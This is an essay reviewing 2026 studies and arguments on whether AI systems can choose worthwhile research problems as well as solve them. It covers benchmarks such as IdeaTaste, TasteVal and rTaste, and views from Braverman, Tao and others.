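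That list of 100 ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so it records what mathematicians had already found worth writing about. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, calls this way of measuring progress the "checklist model" and contrasts it with one in which mathematics is open-ended and people keep renegotiating its purpose. The AI systems worked through a checklist that people took many decades to draw up, so their success is overwhelming evidence that they can solve problems but almost no evidence about whether they can choose them.

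### What people find interesting

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked people and language models to rate problems based on school mathematics competitions. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics each rated ten problems from a set of 18. They thought about each problem for at least a minute, then scored its interest and its difficulty, each from 0 to 100. Twelve models also rated interest and difficulty on these scales, 20 times each.

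The researchers averaged the scores for each problem and compared the averages using R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

However, a model can match the average human rating without matching the spread of ratings. If half the people rate a problem 20 and the other half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but is 30 points away from everyone. Mishra and colleagues therefore also measured how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to reproduce the spread of human ratings. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, 12.4 for Mistral 7B and 21.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 is much better at solving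 math problems than Mistral 7B, but it matched the range of people's interests less closely.

Most of the models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. R² between the two ratings was 0.47 for an average person and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People evidently find some easy problems interesting and some hard ones dull. A system that chose its problems the way these models rate them might end up choosing the hardest ones, like the robots that went wherever their predictions were worst.

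The study is small, and one of its 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", a deliberately dull control that makes agreement easier. Every problem also had a known answer. Judging whether a puzzle is fun to think about for a minute is very different from judging whether a question deserves ten years of work.

### What the authors would do next

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests something closer to a researcher's decision. It uses 80 questions based on 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each question describes a project's goal and results and offers two possible next steps, one recommended in the project's own paper and the other taken from a similar paper. In one example, a team had trained AI agents to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. The team suggested giving the agents tools for following citations and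 judging sources. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders. It counted as agreeing with the authors only if it picked their option both times, which random guessing would do one time in four. The eight models agreed with the authors on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of the pairs. They chose the other option both times on 15.0 to 36.2 per cent, and on the rest they changed their answer when the order changed.

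Ten people answered questions on 23 of the 80 pairs, in one order only, and chose the authors' option 61.1 per cent of the time. Trehan and Chopra do not compare this with the models' scores, because guessing would give 50 per cent when there is only one order. For a rough comparison, half of the pairs on which a model's answer changed with the order can count as agreement, because the model picked the authors' option in one of two attempts. Every model then scores between 54 and 76 per cent, a range that includes the human figure. This is only weak evidence because the people saw so few of the pairs, but it gives no reason to think the models are much worse than people at this task.

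Agreeing with the authors may not require much taste. Their option resembled the project description more closely than the alternative did in 64 of the 80 pairs. A program that always picked the more similar text would have agreed with them 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models did.

### What a field goes on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They had language-model agents search the literature of four areas of computing research, as it stood at the end of 2025, and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how well the proposals matched the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

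The citation overlap between two documents is the number of papers that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 30 papers and they share ten, the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2. For ideas, a language model compares summaries under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more, so each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree under that heading with at least one of the human papers most similar to them. If half of the human papers agree in this way on the type of contribution and one in 16 on the research plan, the weights are 1 and 4.

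Human papers don't match one another very closely either, so Zhong and colleagues use the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. For research on machine learning systems, three of the six models scored as follows when their agents could read one another's earlier proposals:

| | Citations (%) | Ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers, compared with one another | 20.84 | 13.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | 2.76 | 5.95 |
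| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 4.41 | 2.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 4.65 | 2.32 |

Across all areas and models, the proposals reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. Populations up to 17 times larger stayed well below the human level. Newer models were not better at matching ideas, and the oldest model in the table did best, even though later ones may have been trained on some of the 2026 papers. Haiku and Flash-Lite are their makers' small, cheap models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

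The comparison also somewhat favours the humans. When a company releases a striking new system in March, dozens of researchers respond to it in April, so their papers resemble one another. An agent whose library ends in December cannot write about that system.

Given a topic, the agents took up much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers. Their proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach and the plan. We would expect the opposite if language models were excellent at solving problems but had no sense of what matters to a field. Choosing a direction is closest to judging significance, while devising an approach is much closer to solving, and the agents were weaker at devising approaches. Problems are easier to match because people describe them in broader terms, but the pattern still gives some reason to doubt that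 choosing problems is the one thing machines can't do.

### When somebody else has fixed the problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test tries to get the highest possible score on a given problem in AI development, such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions without writing any code. A second model, the same for every model tested, carries out the experiments, so being good at programming gives no advantage. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

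Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The measure is speed:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ hours the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

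The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent jump is therefore in how quickly the models reach a good result, as one would expect if they waste fewer experiments.

The kind of taste that TasteVal measures clearly improves as models become more capable in general. But it is close to metareasoning, because TasteVal already defines what counts as a better result and the model only has to decide which experiments are worth running. The tasks were also chosen to give quick feedback and be easy to check, unlike much research. TasteVal shows that models can now choose experiments better than experts do, but neither has to decide whether the problem is worth investigating.

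### Choosing among one's own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left that decision to the agents. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved more work, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies with different roles. They then forecast the results and ranked the five. Other agents tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, so Kanke could see what the low-ranked choices would have led to, which historians of science can almost never do.

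Three language models judged the results and the proposals. They found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the experiments by the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models, so again general capability seems to help. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents also often had the same idea. For one paper, all eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

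The agents were less good at ranking their proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than picking the experiment the agent had written down first. That comparison is slightly unfair, since an agent may well write its best idea first, but the later reading and forecasting still didn't measurably improve the choice.

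GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proposed 70 experiments, of which 42 went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Claude Opus 5.5, which came top in TasteVal, produced 10 such experiments out of 65. This is probably the clearest sign so far that, among AI systems of similar strength, the one best at pursuing a given problem can be far from the best at finding an unexpected one.

This evidence is only suggestive, because TasteVal's margins of error are wide and two of the three judges in rTaste were also contestants. The judges also recommended a larger follow-up study more often for experiments by Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 than for those by the two GPT models. So which model has better taste depends on whether one prefers a surprising question or a question that looks ready for more funding.

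AI companies may have reached a similar view of their agents. Kanke cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, which assessed four leading companies and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas.

### Mistakes and different values

When a model and people prefer different problems, the model may have made a mistake or may be using different criteria. How well a test can distinguish these possibilities depends on what it counts as right. *TASTE*, by Baig and colleagues (2026), uses experts' preferences as its standard, and according to Kanke, automated judges reproduced those preferences little better than chance.

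| Test | What counts as right |
|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | people's average ratings |
| Trehan and Chopra | the next step the authors recommended |
| Zhong and colleagues | what researchers published the following year |
| *TASTE* | experts' preferences |
| Kanke | the ratings of three language models, after other agents had run the experiments |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | a score on hidden test data |

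Only Jaffe and Sherburn's standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is worthwhile, because they fixed the goal themselves. The four human standards record choices, and researchers choose topics partly because of funding, fashion and the equipment they have. If hundreds of people rush to write about a newly released model, that topic becomes the right answer in IdeaTaste, whether or not anyone will care about it in five years.

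Some of the results help to separate mistakes from different values. Trehan and Chopra took the 169 cases in which a model had firmly rejected the researchers' option and asked again in four other ways. In one, the model had to predict what the researchers behind the project would choose, so a wrong answer was a mistake whatever the model valued. On average, the models kept 67 to 80 per cent of their rejections, depending on the wording, so most of the disagreement looks like poor prediction rather than dissent. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were partial exceptions. They switched to the researchers' option more often when asked to predict it than when the question was reworded in other ways, so they may sometimes have known what the researchers wanted but thought something else would be better.

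Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and published human papers without telling them which were which. The AI proposals lagged least in presentation and most in expected chance of success. The comparison somewhat favors the papers, because the human authors had already tried their ideas and kept the ones that worked. But among the AI proposals, those whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. This suggests that these ideas were weaker rather than overlooked opportunities, though reviewers from the same field may have missed their value too.

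Experts can also err in the other direction, by overrating models' ideas. Kanke describes an earlier comparison in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from researchers. When researchers carried out both sets of ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. So for now, mistakes seem to explain more of the divergence than different values do, but a test that compares models with last year's researchers could not show that a machine had better judgment than those researchers.

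### Who decides what matters

The Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that theorems owe their significance to the value people assign to them. He writes that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", which would apply even to a model that passed every one of these tests. In the past, whoever proved a hard theorem could usually take its importance for granted, but now that proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians have to argue openly about what is worthwhile. To people who call this moving the goalposts, he replies that nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold if somebody invented alchemy.

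If "decide" means having the authority to decide, he is surely right. A friend who always knows which film you will like has not decided what you like. But a claim about authority sets no limit on what machines can do. A machine that predicted mathematicians' considered judgments better than they could themselves could do most of what the faculty in Turing's footnote does, and they might be wise to take its advice. The gold comparison also supports the other side. Alchemy would ruin the price of gold, but dentists could go on using it as before. Similarly, if proofs became easy to produce, proving the Riemann hypothesis would be less impressive, but it would have the same consequences. A machine could find a theorem's consequences, even if they matter only because somebody cares about them.

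Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, puts more weight on what people learn from working on a problem. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that anyone can produce open problems at will, for instance by asking for an absurdly remote digit of pi. Most of them aren't worth attention, he wrote, because they lead to no insights or connections, or because they are so easy or so hard for known techniques that they teach us nothing. In the same thread he called identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". He argued that AI tools have reduced the differences in difficulty across many areas of mathematics, and with that the ability to find promising new problems there.

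This is a serious argument against treating the two skills as independent. If mathematicians recognise a promising problem partly by how it resists the methods they have, then choosing well takes some skill at solving, as Polanyi also thought. Two days later Tao added that when people aim AI at a famous problem without expert supervision, they get the solution but lose the lessons and new targets that a slower search would have brought. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, makes a similar complaint and describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

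The best reply comes from the computer scientist Amit Sahai, whose guest post on Tao's blog, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, and do far more than calculate or rush through arguments a strong researcher would know. If so, machines can supply insights as well as answers. Tao seems to allow for this. On 5 September he suggested that AI companies compete to announce the first new mathematical insight instead of the first solution, which would make little sense if he thought their systems couldn't produce one. His complaint, then, is mostly about what the companies reward.

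Sahai's reply does not fully answer the declaration, though, because the signatories want human understanding. People learn nothing from an idea hidden in a machine's proof until someone extracts it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give academic credit for "motivated explanations" that do this.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect that society will still need mathematicians to formulate questions and set priorities, even if AI becomes so strong that human help with research no longer makes much difference. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too, but argue that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge, not just to accumulate theorems. However, people can understand answers to questions they didn't choose, as undergraduates do. The need for human understanding is a good reason to keep readers, teachers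 and interpreters of mathematics, and a weaker reason to keep people in charge of the questions. Etingof and Gerovitch could answer that people still have to say what they want to understand, a position close to Braverman's.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) argues that selecting problems is "categorically different" from solving them, because it combines theoretical significance, practicality, a community's needs and limited resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. In a search for better battery materials, for example, a program can propose materials with any property its users ask for, but scientists have to decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, more stability or easier manufacture. Bisht and colleagues also worry that AI pulls people towards whatever is easy to measure. They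 cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent.

The battery example describes what today's systems leave to people, but it doesn't show that choosing problems differs in kind from solving them. Recognising a face is also hard to specify formally, and neural networks learned to do it from examples. Solving a hard problem involves many small choices of the same sort, such as which lemma to try or which experiment to pay for, and TasteVal suggests that models already make some of them better than experts.

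Bisht and colleagues also exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant can check a result within seconds. This exemption is odd, since Li and colleagues found that a checker doesn't help tell valuable theorems from trivial ones. If choosing problems were different in kind from solving them, that would be true in mathematics too. Bisht and colleagues end their discussion of the subject by recommending that developers train AI scientists not to rely on others to select their problems, which is sensible only if a machine can learn to choose.
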